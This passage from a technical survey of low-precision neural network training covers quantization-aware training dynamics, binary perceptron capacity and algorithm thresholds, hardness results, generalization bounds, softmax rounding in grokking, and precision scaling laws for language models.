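In the basin, the loss has no curvature across the river, so the approximation predicts that moving sideways does not increase the loss. Minimizing the approximation therefore selects (0, 1), a high-loss point on the valley wall.

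QAT computes the gradient at the rounded point instead. At (0, 1) the wall is steep, with a sideways slope of about 8.7, so the gradient pushes the latent weights back towards the river, and later rounded points follow. Li, Ma and Cui prove that the rounded weights enter the basin within a bounded number of steps. They assume that the basin is wide enough compared with the rounding error, so the theorem may not apply to a very coarse grid. It also covers only the first entry into the basin, so the rounded weights could leave again.

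They compared QAT with continued full-precision training on the same budget, followed by post-training rounding. On ResNet-20 with 2-bit weights, QAT reached 87.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the rounded full-precision network reached 84.51%. With 4-bit weights, the two were nearly equal, at 91.75% for QAT and 91.87% for the rounded network. The river picture predicts this, since rounding to a finer grid rarely moves a weight vector out of the basin. They also plotted the loss along a few directions and found flat strips with steep sides, but the weight space has millions of directions.

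Xu and colleagues report a case that the river picture does not cover. They rounded Qwen-2.5-0.5B to three values per weight and then ran QAT. The rounded model's loss fell from 16.75 to 5.92, while the latent weights' loss rose from 2.99 to 26.68, far worse than the loss of about 11.9 from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens. The rounded model's loss also stayed well above the original's 2.99, so it never got back to a basin around the original solution. At 4 bits, the rounded model's loss fell from 3.68 to 3.23 and the latent weights' loss rose only to 3.47, which is compatible with a river valley.

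Xu and colleagues therefore track the rounded weights rather than the latent loss. Suppose the grid step is 0.1 and an update pushes some latent weights up by 0.001. If these weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, 1% of them lie within 0.001 of the upper boundary and cross it. The rounded value of each of those jumps by 0.1, so the average movement is 0.001, the same as the update. On average, then, the rounded weights follow ordinary gradient descent, but in rare, large jumps.

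The size of the jumps limits how far training can lower the loss. If a weight has gradient g, grid step s and curvature L, a jump in the downhill direction changes the loss by about −|g|s + ½Ls², so it lowers the loss only if |g| is larger than Ls/2. In the run with two weights, L and s are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A jump by one weight lowers the loss at (0, 0), where the gradient is 0.8, but raises it at (1, 0), where the gradient is 0.2. A smaller learning rate makes jumps rarer but no smaller, so it can't remove this limit the way it can in full precision.

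In this model, a weight crosses a boundary with the same probability that stochastic rounding would give it. That suggests latent weights should matter less on fine grids, and Xu and colleagues found this when they trained the same model without latent weights, storing only the integer codes. At 8 bits, where their method is plain stochastic rounding, the final loss was 2.974 both with and without latent weights. At 4 bits QAT had a slightly lower loss, 3.227 against 3.278. At 2 bits a version of their method that favors jumps with strong gradients beat QAT, with 5.753 against 5.943. These results are compatible with those of Li, De and colleagues, who trained binary networks from scratch, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model.

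Both accounts cover only the rounding of weights, not of activations.

### The binary perceptron

No theory predicts how close QAT comes to the best low-bit weights for a real network, because nobody knows the best weights. For a single unit with random data, however, the point beyond which no low-bit solution exists is known exactly.

The binary perceptron is a unit with N weights, each 1 or −1. Given M random input patterns, the task is to find weights that make the weighted sum at least 0 for every pattern, which is equivalent to memorizing M random yes/no labels. The difficulty depends on the density α = M/N, the number of patterns per weight. With real-valued weights, solutions exist up to about two patterns per weight, and linear programming finds them efficiently.

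N binary weights have 2ᴺ possible settings, and each setting satisfies a given random pattern with probability one half. The expected number of settings that satisfy M patterns is therefore 2^(N−M), so solutions cannot be common once there are more patterns than weights. The actual limit is below one pattern per weight. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the expected number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, but almost every set of patterns has none, and a few sets have so many that they account for the average.

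The physicists Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions stop existing above about 0.833 patterns per weight. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proved that solutions exist below this density, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that none exist above it, but each proof relied on an unchecked numerical condition. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified both conditions with computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, which places the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

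As the number of patterns per weight grows, efficient algorithms stop finding solutions before solutions stop existing. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, study algorithms that fix the weights one at a time, choosing each sign after seeing that weight's input in all M patterns and never revising it. A good choice raises the running sums of patterns that are lagging, but one sign can raise them only by a limited total amount, which is spread over more patterns as M grows. Jo and Lee give an algorithm of this kind that succeeds up to 0.327 patterns per weight, and they prove that none succeeds above 0.367, however long it computes.

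Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, go further by relaxing the weights and rounding them gradually. Their algorithm lets every weight lie between −1 and 1, requires each pattern's sum to clear a margin, and moves as far as it can in a random direction. Many weights land exactly on −1 or 1, and the algorithm freezes those, lowers the margin and repeats with the rest. A random walk then rounds whatever is left, using up the remaining margin. Zhang and Li derive exact formulas for each round, and evaluating these numerically indicates that the algorithm succeeds at 0.60.

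| Patterns per weight | What is known |
|---|---|
| below 0.005 | an algorithm by Kim and Roche (1998) provably succeeds |
| up to 0.1 | an algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou (2025) provably succeeds |
| below 0.327 | the one-pass algorithm of Jo and Lee provably succeeds |
| 0.60 | numerical evidence that the algorithm of Zhang and Li succeeds |
| about 0.74 | heuristics that pass messages between weights and patterns succeed in experiments |
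| 0.833 | solutions cease to exist |

Between 0.74 and 0.833, solutions exist but no known efficient method finds them. Nobody has proved that every efficient method must fail there. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) gives an exact threshold for algorithms whose output varies smoothly with the patterns, such as gradient descent, but nobody has yet computed its value for this problem.

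### Isolated solutions and rare clusters

*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved that at every density almost all solutions are isolated: getting from a typical solution to any other requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights. This makes it surprising that any algorithm succeeds.

A typical solution barely satisfies some of its patterns. With N weights, about √N patterns have sums so close to 0 that flipping a single weight can push them below it. For 10,000 weights, that is around 100 patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that a flip breaks each of these patterns independently with probability 1/4. The probability that all 100 stay satisfied is then 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 possible flips leads to another solution.

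A search gets no sign that it is approaching an isolated solution, because setting most of the weights to their correct values does not produce a solution and there are no other solutions nearby. Physicists proposed in 2015 that algorithms succeed because an exponentially small fraction of the solutions lie in large connected clusters, where a search can move between solutions by flipping one weight at a time. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that such clusters exist at low densities.

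Two results support the other half of this explanation, that algorithms miss the isolated solutions. Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke showed in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) that an algorithm whose output changes only a little when the patterns change a little finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. Li and Schoenbach proved in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) that for one-pass algorithms this probability goes to zero as the number of weights grows. If two different choices for the last few weights both led to solutions, those solutions would differ in only a few places and so would not be isolated. To find an isolated solution, a one-pass algorithm must therefore guess the one correct sign for each of these weights, and it cannot recover from a mistake.

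The number of solutions is therefore a poor guide to whether training will find one. Jo and Lee's algorithm almost always ends at one of the rare solutions, and the typical ones that make up most of the count do not contribute to its success. It is uncertain how far this carries over to deep networks, because the perceptron has one unit and random labels, whereas deep networks in practice have many more weights than they need and train on labels that follow patterns.

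### Worst-case hardness

The binary perceptron concerns random data, while Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026), in *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, ask how hard training can be on worst-case data. Weights, biases, activations and data all come from a small set of integers, which in the binary case is 0 and 1. Training here means deciding whether any setting of the weights fits the data with at most a given number of errors.

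They prove that this is NP-hard even for a single output unit with no hidden layer and no errors allowed. The proof turns a known hard problem, exact cover, into training data. Exact cover is the problem of deciding whether some sets can be chosen from a list so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. For example, in the list {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3}, {1, 6}, {2, 5}, {3, 5} and {6}, the first, second and last sets together contain each number from 1 to 6 exactly once. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and subtracts its bias, then replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

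1. Two helper inputs must produce 1 when both are on and 0 when only one is. The only weights and bias that do this are 1, 1 and 1, so the bias is fixed at 1.
2. Every set gets its own input, and a weight of 1 means that the set is chosen. For each element, one training example turns on the inputs of all the sets that contain it and requires the output 0. Since the bias is 1, at most one of those sets can have weight 1.
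3. Another example for each element turns on one extra input as well and requires the output 1. The weights must now add up to at least 2, so exactly one of the sets containing the element has weight 1, and so does the extra input.

Weights that fit all the examples exist exactly when the exact cover exists. A training method that always found such weights quickly could therefore solve exact cover quickly, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

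The problem stays NP-hard for networks with only two inputs and one hidden layer, and for networks in which every unit has only a few connections. Training becomes tractable if the number of inputs, the width of the layers, and either the number of outputs or the number of allowed errors are all small. Image classifiers and language models are far from small on these measures.

Training is hard in the worst case even at full precision. Deciding whether real-valued weights can fit the data is complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger. With low-bit weights, a proposed fit is easy to verify by running the network on the data, because the weights are a short list of integers. Full-precision training still routinely works well on real tasks, so its worst-case hardness is evidently a poor guide to how it performs on them.

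Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a fast quantized training method that finds a perfect fit whenever one exists, for every architecture and dataset. It does not show that QAT will fail on photographs or text, that a fit with a few errors is hard to find on such data, or that the search stays hard when the network has more weights. The proof uses training data built to encode a hard problem and a network only just large enough to represent the solution.

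### Good networks inside random ones

Extra weights can make low-bit solutions so plentiful that a large random network already contains them. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that deleting parts of a large random network can produce a good one without changing the remaining weights.

The XOR network from the first section needs one hidden unit with weights (1, −1) and one with weights (−1, 1). Suppose a layer has 20 units, each with two random signs as weights, and the output adds up whichever units one keeps. Each unit has a 1/4 chance of being a particular one of the two kinds, so the probability that the layer lacks at least one kind is about 2 × 0.75²⁰, or 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, deleting the right 18 units leaves a network that computes XOR, without changing any weights. The search that stalled in the first section had exactly two hidden units, so it had to change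 a weight.

Larger weights can come from sums of random ones. If a target network has a link with weight 5, the random network can have several parallel links in its place, with random 4-bit weights such as 3, −6, 2, 7 and −1, and keeping only the 3 and the 2 gives 5. Ten parallel links have 1,024 subsets, whose sums mostly fall within a few dozen values, so typically many subsets sum to exactly the target weight. Each additional link doubles the number of subsets, and each additional bit of precision doubles the number of possible target weights, so the number of random links needed per target link grows only about as fast as the bit width. With quantized weights the match can be exact, whereas sums of real-valued weights only come close. Proofs of strong lottery ticket theorems build on this kind of argument.

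Whoever stores the network must also record which links survive, as with the sparse networks discussed earlier.

The effect also appears in large networks. Ramanujan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, contains a subnetwork that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The weights in each layer had the same magnitude and random signs, so each surviving weight carried one bit. To find the subnetwork, they gave every weight a high-precision score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and updated the scores with a straight-through gradient. The weights never changed, but the search, like QAT, relied on high-precision numbers that the final network did not keep.

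## Whether fewer bits help or hurt generalization

The generalization gap is a network's expected error on new examples minus its error on its training examples. A network can have a smaller gap than another and still make more errors on new examples. Suppose a 4-bit network gets 10% of its training examples wrong and 12% of new ones, while the full-precision version gets 0% and 8% wrong. The 4-bit network's gap is 2 percentage points, and the full-precision network's is 8. Rounding can shrink the gap just by making the training data harder to fit, so it helps only if the error on new examples falls.

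### A bound from counting

The theoretical case for fewer bits starts from the counting argument in an earlier section, which showed that a network with W weights of b bits each can compute at most 2^(bW) functions. Suppose someone picks one function before looking at any data and tests it on n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 60,000 examples and t = 0.005, this bound is about 5%.

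Training picks the function after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the candidates gives at most 2^(bW) × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√((bW ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The table gives this bound for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

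| Weights | Bits per weight | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.40 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last two bounds are useless, or "vacuous". The bound depends only on the product bW, so it is lower for networks that take up less memory and the same for networks of equal memory, however coarse their weights. It is also only an upper limit on the generalization gap. Going from 4 bits to 1 at fixed W halves the limit, but the actual gap may already have been far below it.

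### Counting bits after compression

Training rarely produces most of the 2^(bW) settings. A better bound assigns each function h a probability P(h) before training and replaces bW ln 2 with ln(1/P(h)), so the guarantee is tighter for functions with a higher prior probability. If all settings have equal probability, the bound reduces to the counting bound.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a prior that favors networks with short descriptions. If a fixed compression scheme can store a network h in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where P(h) is the network's prior probability. For example, if a network with a million binary weights compresses to 5,000 bits, the bound on the gap between its training and test error falls from 2.40 to 0.17 for 60,000 training examples.

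Not every network can be compressed this far, because there are only 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ different files of 5,000 bits. A network that has memorized 60,000 random yes/no labels needs about 60,000 bits under any compression scheme, so the bound on its generalization gap is about 0.59. Its true gap is 0.5, because it makes no errors on the training data and is wrong on half of new examples.

PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, apply to a network drawn at random from a range of similar ones. Each weight adds more to the bound the more precisely it has to be specified. If a weight between −1 and 1 can move by 0.125 either way without harm, specifying it takes 3 bits, enough to identify which eighth of the range it is in. A weight that can move by only 0.0005 takes about 11 bits. A network that tolerates coarse weights therefore has a short description, even if its weights are never rounded.

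### Bounds for language models

Generalization bounds need two adjustments for language models. The usual loss, the number of bits per token, has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability near zero. Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. Because the tokens in a text depend on one another, the researchers also treated each document as one example. Even a large training set has relatively few documents, so the bound was useful only for extremely compressible models. They obtained such models by restricting training to small changes from a random starting network, and these models produced ungrammatical text.

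Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. The difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages to zero, whatever that text is, which is enough for a version of Hoeffding's inequality. Using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they computed bounds for LLaMA-family models with up to 70 billion weights, which others had rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits after training.

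With 70 billion 2-bit weights and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the bound is about 0.20. If each prediction spreads a tenth of its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the loss ranges over about 18 bits. Multiplying the two limits the generalization gap to about 3.6 bits per token. The limit is 5.1 bits with 4-bit weights and 10 with 16-bit weights. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so the bound is meaningful for a low-bit model with a training loss of a few bits.

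The guarantee applies to new next tokens after the passages in the training text, not to new passages. Lotfi and colleagues found that models with a smaller compressed size generally had better bounds, but this does not show that they generalize better. In this calculation, rounding from 4 bits to 2 lowers the limit by about 1.5 bits per token, so the total bound improves even if the training loss rises by 1 bit per token, which would be a serious loss of quality.

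One study found that compression made models lose memorized facts faster than the ability to recognize structured patterns. This supports a weaker argument for fewer bits, that rounding first destroys the information that matters least for generalization. The finding gives no reason to expect a rounded model to beat the original on new text.

### Rounding as a regularizer

A regularizer discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024) argue in *QT-DoG* that rounding during QAT acts as a regularizer by steering training towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely change the loss.

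One argument treats rounding errors as random noise. If the grid step is s and the errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, their variance is s²/12. Near a minimum, this noise raises the loss on average by s²/24 times the sum of the curvatures over all weights. With a step of 0.1, a weight with curvature 100 adds about 0.04 to the loss and a weight with curvature 1 adds about 0.0004, so training on rounded weights should favor flatter minima. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples this penalty.

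Javed and colleagues checked that the rounding errors in a 7-bit layer are spread almost evenly. But random noise changes at every training step, while a weight that doesn't change keeps the same rounding error. Their test with random noise also fits the argument badly. On a benchmark where ordinary training scored 84.7% and 7-bit QAT 87.8%, adding random noise to the weights gave 85.6% at best, with noise of up to 0.000005. Noise of up to 0.0001 lowered the score to 82.9%. In a group of weights whose largest magnitude is 0.1, 7-bit rounding errors reach about 0.0008, eight times the noise level that lowered the score. QAT therefore probably did more for these networks than add noise.

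Rounding the network after training, also to 7 bits, gave 83.7%, slightly worse than no rounding. Any benefit therefore comes from training with the rounding in place.

### Two experiments that disagree

The benchmark, PACS, has 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. The network is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The bounds don't cover this harder test, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Quantization Meets OOD* and got the opposite result. Both groups used a ResNet-50 image classifier and the same QAT method, LSQ, which learns the scales during training. The table gives accuracy on held-out images in the training styles and on images in the unseen style. DomainNet is a much larger dataset of the same kind, with 345 classes.

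| Experiment | Bits | Training styles | Unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javed and colleagues, PACS | full precision | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| | 8 | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| | 7 | 97.3% | 87.8% |
| | 6 | 97.1% | 86.5% |
| | 5 | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, PACS | full precision | 96.4% | 85.3% |
| | 5 | 80.1% | 57.4% |
| | 4 | 80.4% | 57.4% |
| | 3 | 77.4% | 54.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DomainNet | full precision | 62.0% | 41.0% |
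| | 8 | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| | 4 | 61.0% | 39.1% |

Even in the favorable experiment, quantization helped only within a narrow range of bit widths. Javed and colleagues report 84.3% accuracy at 4 bits and 82.8% at 2 bits, both below the full-precision baseline. They also compared several bit widths and starting points for the rounding by accuracy on the unseen style, so the 87.8% at 7 bits is the best of many settings. Choosing the bit width by accuracy on the training styles would also have led to 7 bits, but accuracy on those styles differed by only a few tenths of a point between bit widths.

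SWAD, a full-precision method that looks for flat minima by averaging weights, did slightly better on PACS, with 88.1% accuracy. Other methods can therefore provide the benefit of 7-bit QAT without rounding, although the 7-bit network is more than four times smaller.

Jiang and colleagues blame the disagreement on the starting network. Javed and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on labeled ImageNet photos, which may already have given it information about the "unseen" styles. Jiang and colleagues started from a network trained without labels. When they switched to the ImageNet version, their 4-bit accuracy on art rose from 51.1% to 76.5%. This explains why their 4-bit networks did so much worse than those of Javed and colleagues, but not why 7-bit networks beat a full-precision baseline with the same ImageNet training.

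Other differences between the two studies could explain that. Jiang and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights, while Javed and colleagues present their method as weight quantization. Jiang and colleagues also finished full-precision training before starting QAT, while Javed and colleagues introduced rounding partway through. On PACS, the rounded networks of Jiang and colleagues lost 16 points even on the styles they had trained on, so their loss of accuracy was not limited to unseen styles. On DomainNet, the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen styles hardly changed, from 21.1 points at full precision to 21.8 at 4 bits.

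### Flat around which weights?

The two groups also disagree about flatness. Javed and colleagues measured how much the loss rose when they moved the weights a fixed distance in random directions, and found flatter minima after 7-bit QAT than after ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues plotted the loss around a network with 4-bit weights and activations and found it sharper than around the full-precision one. Both results can be right, because the 4-bit network's coarser grid and rounded activations change the loss surface.

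In QAT, flatness can be measured around either the latent weights or the rounded ones, but only flatness around the rounded weights is relevant to the deployed network. In the 2-bit run by Xu and colleagues, the loss surface appeared flatter around the rounded weights than around the latent ones, which ended with a much higher loss.

Curvature can be misleading even at full precision. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the curvature for the outgoing weight 100 times larger. The rounding penalty is less sensitive to this rescaling because the grid step s for a group of weights normally shrinks along with the weights. If s is ten times smaller, s² is 100 times smaller, which cancels the increase in curvature.

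Jiang and colleagues then added an explicit search for flat minima to QAT. At 8 bits on DomainNet, accuracy on unseen styles rose from 39.1% to 41.3%, slightly above the full-precision 41.0%. The full-precision network was trained without this search, though, and might have gained as much from it. On PACS at 4 bits, their method recovered only 2 of the 28 points that QAT had lost, and a simpler version of the search lowered accuracy further. Flatter minima may help somewhat, but they do not account for most of the accuracy these networks lost to rounding.

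### Linear regression with rounded arithmetic

Linear regression, unlike an image classifier, is simple enough to analyze exactly. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts a number from M inputs, each a random mixture of a much larger set of features. The model goes through N examples once, updating its weights after each, and uses the average of its weights over the run. Stochastic rounding applies to the data, the mixtures, the labels, the weights, the outputs and the gradients. The data vary most in a few directions and progressively less in the others, with the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/iᵃ for some a above 1.

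They prove that, up to constant factors, the error above the unavoidable minimum is at most

1/M′^(a−1) + 1/N′^((a−1)/a) + an extra term,

where M′ and N′ are the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Without rounding, M′ and N′ equal M and N and the extra term is zero. With a = 2, a thousand inputs and a million examples, each of the first two terms is 0.001. If rounding halves the effective data, the second term rises to 0.0014. If it halves the effective model size, the first rises to 0.002.

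Rounding always reduces the effective data and adds the extra term, and Zhang and colleagues prove lower bounds that confirm both effects. Its effect on the model's effective size depends on the kind of error. In integer formats, rounding errors are about equally large for large and small numbers. With a = 2, the hundredth direction has variance 0.0001. If rounding adds noise of that variance in every direction, the noise exceeds the signal in every weaker direction, so a model with a thousand inputs gets little from most directions and its effective size shrinks.

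In floating point, errors shrink along with the numbers. Zhang and colleagues model this as an error proportional to the signal, which leaves the effective model size at M. Their condition also requires the error in a vector to point along the vector itself, which real rounding errors do not do. In E4M3, for example, stochastic rounding leaves the 1 in (1, 1.3) unchanged and turns 1.3 into 1.25 or 1.375, so the error is only in the second number. The theorem therefore describes an idealized floating-point format. Multiplying a whole vector by a random factor scales its strong and weak directions equally, so noise cannot hide the weak ones, and the result for model size follows almost directly from the assumption.

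The integer case also shows precisely how rounding can act as a regularizer. If rounding adds independent noise of variance ε to each input of a linear model, the expected squared error rises by ε times the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression adds exactly this penalty, which helps when a model would otherwise overfit. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, where the model uses each example only once, rounding only makes the bound worse. Because the bound holds up to constant factors, rounding could still help slightly in a particular case.

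### When the loss rounds to zero

Rounding can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. The clearest case involves grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does well on new examples only much later. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, using 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs. With the usual loss and no weight decay (a method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step), the network learned the training pairs perfectly but stayed at chance on the others.

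The failure starts in the loss. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer's logit exceeds the others combined by a margin m, the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When m is 6, e⁻ᵐ is about 0.0025, and bfloat16 rounds 1 + 0.0025 to 1, just as it erased small updates to a weight of 1 in the previous section. The computed probability is then exactly 1, so the loss is 0 and the gradient for the correct answer's logit is 0 instead of −0.0025. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, report that this starts at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64.

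Training drives networks towards these margins. Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce the loss by making all its logits larger, without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients increasingly pointed in this direction. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, making every weight 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. The margins grow until the gradients for the correct answers round to zero, which stops both the growth and any useful learning.

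With more training pairs, the networks started to generalize, but their test accuracy stopped improving when the gradients began to vanish, which happened earliest in float16 and latest in float64. With 40% of the pairs, the networks did not generalize even in float64. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly. After this change, the same kind of network, trained on the same 40% of the pairs, generalized without weight decay.

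The counting bound is the same for the network that generalized and the one that did not, because both have the same number of weights and bits. It is also vacuous, since even with 1-bit weights it would be 2.7 for about 108,000 weights and 5,100 examples.

Replacing the exponential changes the loss itself as well as its rounding errors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of precision. Barron and colleagues isolate it by rearranging the calculation so that it never adds a tiny number to 1, which keeps the gradients accurate and leaves the loss mathematically the same. They trained small networks to compute a² + b² modulo 97 in float32, without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy rose to 61%, then fell to 23% when the margins reached 16.6. With the rearranged calculation, it rose to 85%. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay and the loss computed in bfloat16, average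 test accuracy was 93.3% with the standard calculation and 100% with the rearranged one.

The same rounding error can also appear to help. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on division modulo 97. The training loss spiked repeatedly, and test accuracy jumped at each spike. The spikes disappeared when they computed only the loss in float64. While the gradient for the correct answer is zero, those for the wrong answers are not, so the weights keep drifting. The optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which is tiny by then. When the drift brings some margins back below the threshold, the gradients for those correct answers become nonzero again, and Adam's next update is about 50 times larger than the previous one.

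Barron and colleagues explain the apparent benefit as a side effect of the setup. In networks that normalize their activations before the last layer and use no weight decay, each spike makes the weights larger, so later updates are proportionally smaller. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. With weight decay, the spikes only slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy.

According to Barron and colleagues, margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in large-scale training. The threshold corresponds to a probability of error below one in ten million in float32, but to a confidence of only 99.6% in bfloat16, which a language model can easily reach when it completes a long word. It therefore makes sense to compute the loss in float32 or with the corrected formula, even when the rest of the network runs in bfloat16.

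## What low precision costs as language models grow

Developers cannot afford to train a large language model several times over to compare number formats. They train many small models and fit a formula to the results, called a scaling law, which predicts the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it. The usual form is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to the small runs. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The loss L is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a loss of 3.25 corresponds to a perplexity of about 26.

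### Precision as a discount on weights

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They did more than 465 training runs, mostly with models of 30 to 220 million weights trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the weights, the activations and the attention cache to integers of 3 to 12 bits, separately and together, but left the gradients in high precision. They then checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion weights.

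Their law treats a low-precision model as a high-precision model with fewer weights. It replaces N in the first term with an effective parameter count, N_eff, which is N multiplied by three factors, one each for the weights, the activations and the cache. Each factor has the form

1 − e^(n − P/γ),

where P is the number of bits, γ determines how fast the factor approaches 1 as P grows, and n shifts the curve. The main text of the paper leaves out n to keep the formula short, but the fitted constants include it. They are γ = 2.67 and n = 0.30 for weights, 2.21 and 1.41 for activations, and 0.96 and 2.42 for the cache. The table shows what these constants imply when all three use the same number of bits.

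| Bits | Weight factor | Activation factor | Cache factor | N_eff / N | N_eff relative to N at equal training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For a model with 220 million weights and 13 billion training tokens, the three terms of the loss in 16-bit precision are 0.31, 0.17 and 2.76, which add up to about 3.25. At 8 bits the first term rises to 0.34 and the loss to 3.28. At 4 bits the effective number of weights falls to 42 million, the first term rises to 0.71 and the loss to 3.64, which makes the perplexity almost 50% higher than at 16 bits. A 4-bit model would need about five times as many weights to reach a loss of 3.25.

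The last column shows the basis for the advice that Kumar and colleagues draw from the law. They assume training compute is proportional to N × D × P, so an 8-bit model with twice as many weights needs the same compute as a 16-bit one. Its effective count is 1.66 times as large. The effective count for a given amount of compute peaks near 7 bits at every budget, because precision affects the loss only through the effective count. They conclude that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for pretraining, and that going below 4 bits would make models disproportionately large. If the number of weights is fixed in advance, extra bits are the only way to raise the effective count, and the best precision grows with the logarithm of the budget.

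### A law for floating-point formats

Kumar and colleagues fitted their constants to integers, while developers mostly train in floating point. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), which calls its own formula the Capybara law, found that bit width alone predicted the loss badly for very short floating-point formats. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* covers 366 runs, on models of 41 to 679 million weights and 10 to 100 billion tokens. The runs varied the exponent bits x, the mantissa bits m and the number g of values that share a scale. The Capybara law keeps the three original terms and adds a fourth:

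(D^0.52 / N^0.24) × log₂ g / (11,335 × (x + 0.5)^3.19 × (m + 0.5)^2.95).

When every value has its own high-precision scale, g is 1 and the extra loss is zero. When both formats use the same scales, the extra loss is about 80 times larger in E2M1, a 4-bit format with two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, than in E4M3. According to the formula, the best split between exponent and mantissa bits is E2M1 for 4 bits, E4M3 for 8 and bfloat16 for 16, all of which developers already use.

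In the law of Kumar and colleagues, the loss added by training in low precision does not depend on the amount of data D, but in the Capybara law it grows with D, so beyond some critical amount of data, further training raises the loss. For a model with a billion weights and 128 values per scale, the critical amount is 1,730 trillion tokens in bfloat16, 27 trillion in E4M3 and 0.4 trillion in E2M1.

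NVIDIA's much larger run, with 12 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, contradicts this last prediction. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the NVFP4 format, which stores each value in E2M1, with possible sizes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every 16 values share an E4M3 scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per value, and the whole tensor shares another scale in float32. In a block whose largest value is 0.9, the scale is 0.9/6, or 0.15. The weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 from the first section then become 6, −1.5 and 3 times the scale, or 0.9, −0.225 and 0.45.

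According to the Capybara law, the loss of this 12-billion-weight model should have stopped falling at about 1.2 trillion tokens. By 10 trillion tokens it should have been about 0.12, or 5%, higher than in high precision. NVIDIA compared the run with one in float8, for which the law predicts almost no penalty. The gap in validation loss stayed below 1% until the learning rate began to fall at 8 trillion tokens, and ended slightly above 1.5%.

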